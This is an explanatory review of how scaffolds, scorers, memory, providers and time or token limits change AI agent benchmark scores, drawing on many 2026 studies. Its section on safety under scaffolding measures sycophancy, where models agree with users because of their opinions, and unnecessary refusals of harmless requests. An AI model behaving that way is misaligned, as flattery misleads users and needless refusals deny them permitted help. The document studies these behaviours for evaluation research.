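*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons why OpenAI's models did surprisingly badly on the benchmark. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of its past moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises the older conversation instead of dropping it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on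 the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize later tried a similar set-up and also found a large effect. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that kept its reasoning and used compaction, though at different reasoning settings. With both at the highest setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the adapted scaffold in November 2026. It scored 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

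The scaffold cannot fully explain the GPT-6 result, which Constantin (2026) covered under the headline *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The same two changes brought GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3%, although on a different set of games. With the standard scaffold, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. Astra did need the better scaffold to get close to 100%.

The scaffold also changed how much reasoning seemed to matter. With the standard scaffold, Astra scored 17.5% at the low reasoning setting and 62.7% at the highest. With the adapted one, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning off. An evaluator could have concluded that reasoning was decisive or almost irrelevant, depending on the scaffold. However, scores so close to 100% leave little room for reasoning to help.

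Strands Agents, which makes a scaffold, reports an even larger jump for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, from an official 30.16% to a self-reported 99.95%. The two scores may come from different sets of games.

### When a better scaffold made no difference

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert hours, that the model completes half the time. It usually runs models under plain scaffolds of its own, and critics suspected that commercial products would do much better. METR published a test of this in February 2026, comparing Claude Code with ReAct, both running Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe, both running GPT-5. Triframe is a general scaffold in which, before every action, an adviser suggests a strategy, several copies of the model propose actions, and other copies rate them. Triframe then runs only the highest-rated action.

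METR used a bootstrap to check whether a difference could be due to chance. It resampled its results at random many times and recalculated both time horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, so the two were practically even. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so if anything Codex did worse. By the usual convention, a scaffold must win at least 97.5% of the samples to count as significantly better.

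METR also checked whether Claude Code was limited by its token budget, but raising the budget from 8 million tokens to 32 million barely changed the result. However, METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that might use Codex better, and it thought minor changes to both products could help moderately. The bootstrap percentages also measure how often one scaffold won, not by how much, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

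*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, by Vats and Golev, reports a similar result for three open-source scaffolds and two models on 50 command-line tasks. Changing the scaffold changed the same model's success rate by between 0 and 8 percentage points, or at most four tasks. Token use differed far more, with one scaffold using up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another.

### What separates large gaps from small ones

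METR's scaffolds could all run commands, show the model the results and submit its work, which are the basic things an agent needs. METR also looked for faults in the runs where the commercial products did much worse than its own scaffolds. It found, for example, that the scorer had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and it re-scored them.

The largest score gaps occur when one scaffold lacks something the model needs. The bare version of OpenClaw had no reliable way to submit a solution, the standard scaffold for ARC-AGI-3 discarded the model's reasoning, and Goose lacked a tool that Qwen kept trying to call. Scores from scaffolds without such a defect mostly differ by less than 10 points, though Gemini's scores on GAIA differed by 11 points between two planning scaffolds.

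Limited resources probably widen the gaps between scaffolds. Lewis's scaffold solved many more tasks when the context was very small, and managing context well should help less when everything fits. The model's strength also matters, because a strong model can often work around a missing tool. The best scaffold also varies by model, so a comparison can show little difference because each model already has a scaffold that suits it. METR's preliminary tests suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, and those scaffolds were the baselines for the commercial products.

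### Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

Yunbei Zhang and colleagues argue that the scaffold often changes the score, at least on long tasks and among leading models of similar ability. They reason that a model receives only what the scaffold puts into its context, retains nothing else, and can respond to an error only if the scaffold reports it. In their view, a better model makes fewer errors, but the scaffold determines what happens after an error.

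The last step is too strong. When Goose rejected a request for a missing tool, other models switched to the command line, but Qwen often did not. They all used the same scaffold, so the difference in how they responded to the error came from the models.

Yunbei Zhang and colleagues tested three models with three scaffolds on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal scaffold kept the whole history and never retried failed tools. The improved scaffold shortened the history, retried failed tools, and gave clearer error messages. The full scaffold also checked the agent's work at each step and could return to an earlier state.

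| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model under the same scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5. In the logs from the minimal scaffold, models often found a plausible repair but then ran out of steps or lost track of what they had learned, which may explain the scaffold's larger effect. Each of the three models came first under one of the scaffolds, although Kimi's lead over GPT-5.4 was half a point, or one attempt in 200.

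The study's design favoured this result. Yunbei Zhang and colleagues picked the three models because they scored within a point of one another on a public leaderboard, and built the scaffolds to range from bare to fully equipped. Testing similar models on very different scaffolds will almost always make the scaffold look more important than the model. Without the minimal scaffold, the average gap between scaffolds falls from 10.0 points to 5.2, while the gap between models stays just under 4.

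They say that their claim would fail if an experiment on long tasks, with comparable models, found more variation between models than between scaffolds. The other studies' published scores allow a rough test. In the table below, the "scaffold gap" is the difference between a model's best and worst scaffold, averaged over the models. The "model gap" is the difference between the best and worst model under one scaffold, averaged over the scaffolds. Both are in percentage points.

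| Comparison | Scaffold gap | Model gap |
|---|---|---|
| Yunbei Zhang and colleagues, 3 models | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Starace, harder level, 3 leading models, all attempts | 12.1 | 16.4 |
| The same without faulty attempts | 16.8 | 11.0 |
| Yao and colleagues, 8 models run through their providers | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| The same plus 2 smaller models | 9.9 | 20.0 |

In the GAIA study, the models differ more than the scaffolds if attempts affected by Anthropic's error code count as wrong, but the scaffolds differ more if those attempts are excluded. If the loop is also excluded because it uses different tools, the two gaps are almost equal, at 5.5 and 6.2 points.

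Harness-Bench is a fairer test, because its seven scaffolds are products that people use and none was built to be bad. Among the eight models that the researchers ran through their providers, the model gap and the scaffold gap are practically the same. Adding Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B makes the model gap twice as large as the scaffold gap. Each combination of model and scaffold ran only once, so chance inflates all four gaps.

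The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the one Yunbei Zhang and colleagues lead with. When leading models are similar and the scaffolds work, the choice of scaffold affects the score about as much as the choice of model. A defective scaffold can matter far more than the model, but the model matters more than the scaffold when the models being compared vary widely in ability.

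## Can one confound hide or imitate another?

In Starace's GAIA experiment, a difference in tools may have been mistaken for an effect of planning. This kind of mix-up happens easily because changing the scaffold can also change the question's format or make the scorer misread the reply. Two 2026 studies examined such cases in detail.

### How a scaffold removed the answer options

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether scaffolds change how safe a model appears to be. Six models answered up to 2,617 questions, once directly and once under each of three scaffolds, which gave 60,112 scored answers. The questions came from four benchmarks:

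- BBQ tests for social bias with questions about short passages.
- TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions.
- A sycophancy test checks whether a model agrees with users just because they hold strong opinions.
- XSTest and OR-Bench, combined into one test, check whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that only sound harmful.

The first scaffold was an act-and-observe loop with three simple tools. In the second, a critic (the same model with different instructions) reviewed the answer, and the model could revise it once. The third, called map-reduce, split each question among several workers. Models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when prompted directly, 75.1% in the loop, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. The map-reduce rate is 7.3 percentage points below direct prompting (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1).

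It would be easy to conclude that models behave less safely when they divide up their work. But map-reduce also changed the question. Suppose a BBQ passage mentions Robert and Margaret, and the question is which of them did something that the passage doesn't attribute to either. The options are "Robert", "Margaret" and "Not answerable", and the last is correct. The scaffold then goes through three steps:

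1. The model reads the whole question with its options and writes up to three sub-questions.
2. Each worker, a separate call to the same model, answers one sub-question without seeing the original question.
3. A final call receives the workers' answers together with the original question and options, and chooses an option.

A worker at the second step usually isn't shown that "Not answerable" is a possible answer. If it names Robert, the final call may adopt that answer. Gringras logged the text that each call received in 150 runs of this scaffold. Answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs at the first step and 75 of the 150 at the last, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers.

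### Restoring the options

To find out how much this mattered, Gringras built a version of map-reduce that gave every worker the options and told it to consider them. Five models answered 100 questions each from BBQ and TruthfulQA, the two benchmarks on which map-reduce did worst.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.5% | 78.5% | 93.0% |
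| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.0% | 50.5% | 70.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 84.5% | 67.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 73.0% | 79.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.0% | 71.5% | 71.5% |

On average, map-reduce lowered the models' scores by 17.3 points, and restoring the options recovered 10.3 of those points, about 60%. Opus recovered nearly all of its loss and Llama recovered none. Some of the recovery may have come from the added instruction rather than the options.

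The workers also lacked the rest of the original question, except what the model had copied into the sub-questions, and this may explain some of the remaining loss. In a small test with DeepSeek on 50 BBQ questions, Gringras's map-reduce scaffold lost 28 points. A map-reduce chain from LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, did show its workers the original question and lost only 4 points.

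Longer reasoning does not seem to explain the drop in scores under map-reduce. When five models reasoned step by step with the question left whole, their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points. On the same 200 questions, map-reduce lowered their scores by 5.5 to 30 points.

### Why the format effect can't simply be subtracted

If the loss of options causes part of the scaffold effect, an evaluator might try to measure the effect of format separately and subtract it. Gringras gave five models 220 questions with and without options. The table includes two comparison tests that don't measure safety, MMLU and a set of factual questions about AI.

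| Benchmark | With options | Without options | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The format changed scores by about 5 to 20 points, except on the facts about AI. It also changed which model looked least sycophantic. GPT-5.2 came first with options, at 57.1% to Opus's 42.1%, but Opus came first without them, at 75.0% to GPT-5.2's 60.0%.

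Removing the options raised scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA, but map-reduce lowered them, so subtracting the format difference would correct the scores in the wrong direction. The effect of losing the options depends on what the rest of the scaffold does with the answers. In the format experiment, a scorer judged the open answer directly, whereas in map-reduce the final call had to turn open answers into a choice among options the workers had never seen.

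The format experiment has its own confound. A program extracted the letter from multiple-choice answers, but a language model judged the open ones. If the judge was too lenient, some of the gains are marking errors. The MMLU score fell, which is evidence against leniency on every benchmark, but the judge had separate instructions for each one and may have been lenient on only some. Another model checked 30 of the open BBQ answers and found no lenient marks. Gringras considers re-marking by people who don't know the first result a stronger check, but nobody has done it.

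Some MMLU questions also make little sense without their options. Leaving out three questions that referred to missing options reduced the MMLU gap under direct prompting from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

### How to show that an effect is negligible

The one-point difference for facts about AI is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that format has no effect there. The test had only ten questions, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −16 to +15 points. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that a non-significant result can mean there is no meaningful difference or that the study was too small to find one.

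Equivalence testing separates these two cases. It came from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. Nobody can prove that a difference is exactly zero, so the researcher first chooses a margin within which a difference would be too small to matter. Gringras chose 2 percentage points in either direction, before collecting the data. The usual method then runs two tests. One checks whether the data rule out a true effect of −2 points or lower, and the other whether they rule out +2 points or higher. If both succeed at the 5% level, the conditions count as equivalent. This gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. (The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error at its own end.)

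An ordinary significance test and an equivalence test together have four possible outcomes, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, sets out. All four occur in Gringras's results:

- The loop lowered safety by 0.8 points overall, with a 90% interval of −1.19 to −0.30. The effect is significant but negligible.
- On BBQ alone, the loop's interval was −0.72 to +0.31, so the effect is negligible and not significant.
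- Map-reduce had a significant effect that was far outside the margin.
- The format gap for facts about AI is undetermined, since the data rule out neither zero nor a large effect.

Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. If models answer about 75% of questions safely and there is truly no difference, Lakens's approximation gives

n = 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 × (1.645 + 1.282)²/0.02²,

or about 8,000 answers per condition, for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence within 2 points. (Using the same questions in both conditions reduces this number.) Gringras had about 15,000 per condition. By comparison, two identical scores of 77% on one run each of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions would have a 90% interval of about ±7 points.

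Choosing the margin requires judgement. A loss of 1.5 points counts as negligible under a 2-point margin, but it could matter to a company whose model answers millions of sensitive questions. Tomek and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers state the margin prominently and justify it.

### Effects that cancel out

An average can also pass an equivalence test because large effects cancel out. The critic scaffold changed overall safety by 0.8 points, well within the margin, but larger changes on individual benchmarks offset each other. These are the changes from direct prompting on each benchmark, in percentage points.

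| Benchmark | Loop | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

Only four of these twelve effects pass the equivalence test: the loop's on the first three benchmarks, and the critic's on the last.

Opposite effects on different models can also cancel out in an average. Map-reduce barely changed the average sycophancy score, but Opus's share of independent answers fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, and Llama's rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. A company that relied on the average would have badly misjudged the effect on either model.

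Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in about half of its sets of sub-questions, and Llama in about a quarter. Llama gave an independent answer 35.8% of the time when it left them out and 12.4% when it included them. For Opus the figures were 46.0% and 18.7%. Llama may have improved because its workers often had no indication of what the user wanted to hear. But the prompt for the final call always included the user's views, and the questions on which a model mentions those views may differ from the others in ways that also affect the answer.

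Cancellation also makes one of the study's headline comparisons misleading. The choice of scaffold accounts for 0.5% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of benchmark for 15.1%, but the 0.5% includes only each scaffold's average effect, which can hide large differences in particular cases. For DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, the best and worst of the four conditions were 47.5 points apart. The benchmark's share is large partly because some benchmarks are much harder than others, which has little to do with how reliably they measure safety.

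### Wording that looks like a scaffold effect

The critic's effect on BBQ may come from its instructions rather than from having a second agent. The critic looked for bias, and accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions whose passage contained the answer but rose slightly on questions that had no answer.

Gringras tested this with a chain of four calls in which only the wording of the instructions changed. With minimal instructions, the chain changed each model's BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points. With instructions to check aggressively for bias, all six models scored 2.3 to 22 points lower than under direct prompting. Models answered "unknown" to 31.6% of the questions that had an answer, up from 9.4%. But aggressive instructions to check for misconceptions raised every model's score on TruthfulQA.

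The wording of the review instructions, a prompt effect, probably caused much of the difference between one agent and two. An evaluator who compared the two setups would have attributed the difference to the number of agents.

### When the scorer creates the finding

Scaffolds also change how models write, which can cause scoring errors. In an earlier version of the paper, Gringras detected refusals by searching for keywords, as Abbas and colleagues' first program did. A keyword scorer can misclassify an agent's long reasoning about a request as partial compliance. On XSTest and OR-Bench, the agreement between Gringras's keyword scorer and the language model that later replaced it was only 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

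The keyword scorer would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. It flagged 39.3% of the calls inside the scaffolds as leaking information, while the language model flagged 4.4%. DeepSeek's handling of borderline requests shifted by −14.2 points with the keyword scorer and by +3.6 points with the language model. The remaining finding, a fall in unnecessary refusals under map-reduce, appeared with both scorers, at 15.3 and 13.7 points.

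Two bugs produced equally convincing results in a side test of commercial agent toolkits. When the scoring program found no answer in the expected form, it looked for any single capital letter, so it read "I can determine that..." as the answer "I". OpenAI's toolkit encouraged long replies and another toolkit, CrewAI, encouraged one-letter replies, so OpenAI's appeared 48 points worse on facts about AI. Fixing the program reduced the gap to 15 points. Statistical checks had not revealed the bug because they all used the same faulty marks. The second bug left the answer options out of the BBQ prompts. No model under any toolkit ever chose "unknown", which looked like a dramatic increase in bias until Gringras read the prompts.

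Even in the main experiment, some of the apparent harm arose because the program failed to read answers. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, it could not find Opus's answer in 5.7% of map-reduce replies, compared with 0.3% under direct prompting. Counting these replies as unsafe gives a loss of 14.7 points, and leaving them out gives 10.7. The 10.7-point loss is closer to the effect on Opus's choices, though the unreadable replies may have come from harder questions.

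Opus also helped write the software for this experiment, so the prompts and extraction rules may suit it better than they suit the other models. Gringras repeated the main analysis without Opus, and the loss under map-reduce shrank from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remained highly significant. The small effects of the other two scaffolds were no longer significant. This check can't detect every bias of this kind. Repeating the study with software that another model helped write would be a better test.

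### Two faults that hid each other

ComtradeBench, the trade-records benchmark on which a simple script nearly matched two leading models, had a faulty scorer as well as a scaffold that did the models' work. Zhang and colleagues found that the scorer never compared the submitted records with the correct ones. It assessed correctness by checking whether the number of submitted lines matched the number the agent had declared, and robustness by checking whether the agent's log mentioned a retry.

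The scorer graded three prepared submissions for a task with 2,345 records. The submission with correct records and the one with 2,345 invented records both scored 98.7 out of 100, while an empty file with a tidy log scored 64.8. In a separate test, correct records lost 39.8 points when the accompanying description contradicted them.

Zhang and colleagues then changed the scaffold and the scorer separately and together, which makes a 2 × 2 experiment. The new scaffold left the model to fetch pages, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and submit the records. The new scorer compared the records with the correct set and computed

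F₁ = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall),

where precision is the share of submitted records that are right and recall is the share of correct records that the agent submitted. An agent that submits two thirds of the records without any errors scores 2 × 1 × 0.667/1.667, or 80%. Seven models each did one task, removing duplicates, five times. All scores are out of 100.

| Model | Old scaffold, old scorer | Old scaffold, new scorer | New scaffold, old scorer | New scaffold, new scorer |
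|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.7 | 100 | 90.2 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7 | 100 | 94.8 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 98.7 | 100 | 76.8 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.7 | 100 | 78.1 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 98.7 | 100 | 61.4 | 40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.7 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.7 | 100 | 52.3 | 0 |

Changing only the scorer did not change the ranking. The old scaffold produced the same file whichever model it ran, so even a perfect scorer could not have told the models apart. Someone who fixed the scorer and saw seven scores of 100 might have concluded that all seven models were excellent at the task.

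Changing only the scaffold gave the models different scores, but the old scorer still graded them inaccurately. GPT-5 trailed Sonnet by 18 points although both submitted perfect records, and Llama got 52.3 without submitting a correct one. Fixing the scaffold was still more useful than fixing the scorer, because no scorer could have shown any difference between the models with the old scaffold. Once the scaffold was changed, the four models with perfect records ranked above the other three even with the old scorer.

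The old scorer also led Zhang and colleagues to a false finding in their own research. Before collecting data, they had predicted that faults that grow worse as an agent makes progress would do more harm than steady faults of the same average strength. With the old scorer, GPT-5 scored 1.1 points lower under growing faults, even though the records it submitted were equally accurate in both conditions. The difference was statistically significant and met their criterion for success.

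### Is it enough that the model makes the decisions?

Zhang and colleagues turn this into a general argument about S(m, h, j), the score of a model under a given scaffold and scorer. Suppose the scaffold makes every decision that matters and the scorer checks only the form of the result. Then S is the same for any two models that fill in the scaffold's template equally well, so nobody can learn anything about the models from it. If instead the model makes all the decisions and better work always gets a higher score, a difference between two models facing the same records and faults must come from their behaviour.

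This leads to a condition for reading a score as a model's ability:

D_claimed ⊆ D_model.

D_claimed is the set of decisions that the benchmark is supposed to test, and D_model is the set that the scaffold leaves to the model. Every decision in D_claimed must also be in D_model. If any are missing, the evaluator can give them back to the model or attribute the score to the whole system.

As Zhang and colleagues point out, the condition is necessary but not sufficient. They distinguish three levels of scaffolding. At L0 the scaffold does everything, and at L2 the model does. At L1 the scaffold handles the routine work, and the model only decides whether to retry or skip a page after a fault. In 120 runs at L1, no model ever skipped, and all three models averaged 83.2. The models were free to skip, but retrying carried no penalty, so they had no reason to. So models must also choose differently,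 and their choices must affect the result.

Even meeting this condition is not enough, because it only ensures that the test leaves enough for the model to do, and the test may still demand too much. At L2 the model has to write out every record in a single submission. One task had 750 records of about 54 tokens each, or some 40,000 tokens, but the test allowed only 6,000 tokens, or 12,000 for reasoning models. That left room for about 111 records, or 222 for reasoning models, so even a flawless model could not have scored above 26 or 46, respectively. Zhang and colleagues excluded this task from their averages for that reason. The same demand may explain why Llama scored zeros at L2, since Llama fetched most of the records at L1.

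GPT-4o's score of 40 on removing duplicates has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues repeated the task 30 times and read the transcripts. GPT-4o always requested page 0 first, but the service numbers its pages from 1 and rejected the request. The error message carried the same "retry" flag as a temporary fault. In 14 runs GPT-4o then tried page 1, got the records, removed the duplicates correctly and received a perfect score. In the other 16 it kept requesting page 0 and eventually submitted no records. The score therefore measured how well GPT-4o recovered from a misleading error message, even though GPT-4o made every decision itself and the scorer was accurate.

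Gringras's map-reduce scaffold would also meet the condition, since the model wrote the sub-questions, answered them and chose the final option. But the scaffold still changed the result by withholding information from the model. An evaluator therefore has to check what information the model was given, as well as which decisions it could make.

### How common is the double fault?

ComtradeBench's combination of faults may be rare. Besides examining their own benchmark, Zhang and colleagues classified the scorers of eight others, some by running them and some by reading their code. None of the eight graded only the form of a submission. Six mainly checked the outcome, such as the final answer or the state of a database, and one checked whether a request matched a specification. The last, ToolBench, relied on a language model's judgment with no correct answer for comparison, so a plausible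 made-up answer could pass.

τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers such as shoppers, got a closer check. Its scorer gave full marks to a recorded successful run and zero to copies with a wrong database entry or a wrong answer. However, 5 of the 115 shop tasks required no database change and no answer, so an agent that did nothing would pass them.

Zhang and colleagues next ran three models on 15 τ-bench tasks under each of the four scaffolds that come with the benchmark. GPT-4o solved 66.7% under one scaffold and 40.0% under another, and the order of the models changed too. They count this as a failure of their condition, but the evidence is weak. The 26.7-point gap is only four tasks, and when they reran one combination of model and scaffold unchanged, its score rose by two tasks, from 73.3% to 86.7%. None of the differences between a model's best and worst scaffolds was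 significant. Scores can also differ between scaffolds for reasons unrelated to who makes the decisions, such as how each scaffold handles badly formed requests. Fifteen tasks per combination were too few to establish a scaffold effect or rule out a large one.

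## How do computing resources and model providers affect a score?

The notation S(m, h, j) leaves out computing resources and the model provider. An agent needs memory and time for the programs it runs, and the model often runs on another company's servers. These conditions can change a score even when the model, scaffold and scorer stay the same, and evaluators rarely report them.

### How much memory the agent gets

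Anthropic noticed the effect of memory while setting up Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks. Anthropic's scores did not match the public leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system gave each container (the isolated environment in which the agent works) exactly that amount and shut it down if it used more, even for a moment. The leaderboard's system let containers exceed the recommended amount temporarily.

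In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict limits to no limits, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. With no limits, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points, or about five tasks.

As agents were given more computing resources, most of the fall in errors came before most of the rise in success. Tripling the recommended amount cut errors by 3.7 points, but success rose by less than 2 points, which could easily be chance. Most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely cut errors by only another 1.6 points, while success rose by almost 4 more. Even if every run saved from a crash had succeeded, that would explain less than half of this second rise. The agents were also solving tasks in ways that had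 been impossible with less memory.

One task, fitting a type of statistical model called a Bayesian network, shows how resource limits can favour one AI model over another. Some models start by installing several large data-analysis libraries. Under strict limits, the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs little memory. Both approaches can succeed under generous limits, so strict limits give an advantage to models that write lean code.

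Giving an agent up to about three times the recommended memory mainly removes a fault in the test. Memory beyond that changes what the agent can do, and therefore what the score measures. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify two amounts for each task, a guaranteed minimum and a higher limit at which the system shuts the container down.

The effect is smaller on tasks that need less memory. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, increasing the memory fivefold raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to distrust leads of less than 3 points on agent benchmarks unless the evaluators have documented and matched their settings. Moderate changes in resources moved its Terminal-Bench score by almost 2 points, and sampling error adds another 1 or 2. The 3-point rule is only a rough guide, since scores at the most extreme settings differed by 6 points.

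Evaluators can also report results with and without the runs that crashed, as *TerminalWorld* (2026) does. If 60 of 100 runs succeed and 6 crash, the success rate is 60% with the crashed runs and 64% without them. Anthropic's results suggest that leaving out crashed runs overstates the success rate when the crashes come from a lack of memory.

### Which company runs the model

Anyone can download an open model, but the large ones need expensive hardware, so many evaluators pay a provider to run them. Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, and every model's score depended on the provider. It found several causes:

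- Some providers refused requests that arrived too quickly, which is called rate limiting.
- Some sent back empty or unfinished answers, or cut answers off at a lower limit than they advertised.
- Amazon's service did not receive the reasoning setting from OpenRouter, which passes requests on to providers. One of OpenAI's gpt-oss models therefore performed the same at all three reasoning levels.

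Epoch AI marked a question wrong if the request kept failing, so a busy server could lower a score just as a lack of knowledge would. Providers also had more trouble with the recently released GLM-4.6 than with an established Qwen model. Evaluators want to test new models immediately, so the first scores they publish are probably the least reliable.

Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, investigated odd benchmark scores that users had reported. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of them to wrong sampling settings, such as the temperature. The company now enforces the right settings on its own service. It also found widespread differences between its service and other providers', and has published tests that providers can use to check their set-ups. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes a "broken" first attempt to match Moonshot's service by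 running the same model on the open-source program vLLM. Moonshot's service had made 1,286 tool calls without a formatting error.

A provider may also compress a model to save money. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services with answers from Meta's original Llama models. Answers from 11 of the services followed a different statistical distribution, though not necessarily a worse one. *Forty Questions* (2026) reports that providers on OpenRouter declare from 4 to 16 bits per number, and some do not declare a figure. Prices for the same model differ by a factor of up to thirty. But compression may matter less than unfinished answers. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) found that many published losses from compression are smaller than the benchmark's sampling noise.

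Evaluators who run the model themselves still have to choose an inference engine, the software that carries out the model's calculations. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five engines with a reference program, using the same weights, prompts and hardware, and a temperature of zero. A small DeepSeek reasoning model scored 78.5% on the mathematics problems of GSM8K with the reference program and 61.9% with an engine called Ollama. Excluding Ollama, the largest gap for that model on these problems was 4.9 points. A larger Qwen reasoning model's scores on the same problems stayed within 0.4 points whichever engine ran it.

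Some of the differences come from default settings that change the token probabilities, and an evaluator can correct these settings. Others come from rounding. Engines do the same sums in different orders and round the results differently, so two almost equally probable tokens can swap rank. If the model then writes a different token, the rest of its answer may change too. The models' order stayed the same across engines in 19 of 20 comparisons, but most of these models were far apart in ability. Pape and colleagues also examined about 35,000 machine-learning papers and found that researchers rarely report which engine they used.

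Closed models have a similar problem, because a company may offer the same model through both a chat product and an API, which lets programmers use the model in their own software. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared seven chat products from three companies with the closest matching APIs. Companies generally don't reveal exactly which model version a chat product uses, so some of the differences may come from comparing different versions.

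### Time limits

A slow provider matters more if the test has a time limit. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the benchmark, timed out. The share was 68% under Claude Code and 18% under Google's Gemini CLI, though these scaffolds ran different models.

A time limit can also make a difference in speed look like a difference in ability. With the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher under Codex than under Terminus-2, the benchmark's own scaffold. When Buchanan and colleagues made the limit 32 times as long, most of this gap disappeared. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 had scored lower mostly because it was slower.

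Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, removed both the time and the memory limits from Terminal-Bench 2.0 for 13 closed models. These are four of the results:

| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.6% | 66.3% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
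| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 4 or 5 points, so the two smaller gains could be due to chance. Gupta and colleagues also adapted the prompts to each company's models and warn against using the scores to rank companies. But the large gains for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 mean that scores under the usual limits understate what those models can do. As with prompt layouts, the same limits can lower some models' scores more than others'.

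Some of the lost time comes from delays the agent did not cause, such as slow replies from the model's server, or slow downloads when several tasks on one machine share its internet connection. Anthropic has noticed that its scores vary with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, although it has not measured this effect.

### Token limits

A token limit does not depend on server speed, but it can still stop a model before it finishes. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) gave Qwen3-8B the same 1,319 mathematics problems with different limits on answer length.

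| Token limit | Answers cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.2% |

If a large share of answers reach the token limit, the score partly measures the limit. Reasoning models need a higher limit because their reasoning usually counts towards it. In another run with reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B used all 256 tokens for reasoning, never reached an answer, and scored 8.4%.

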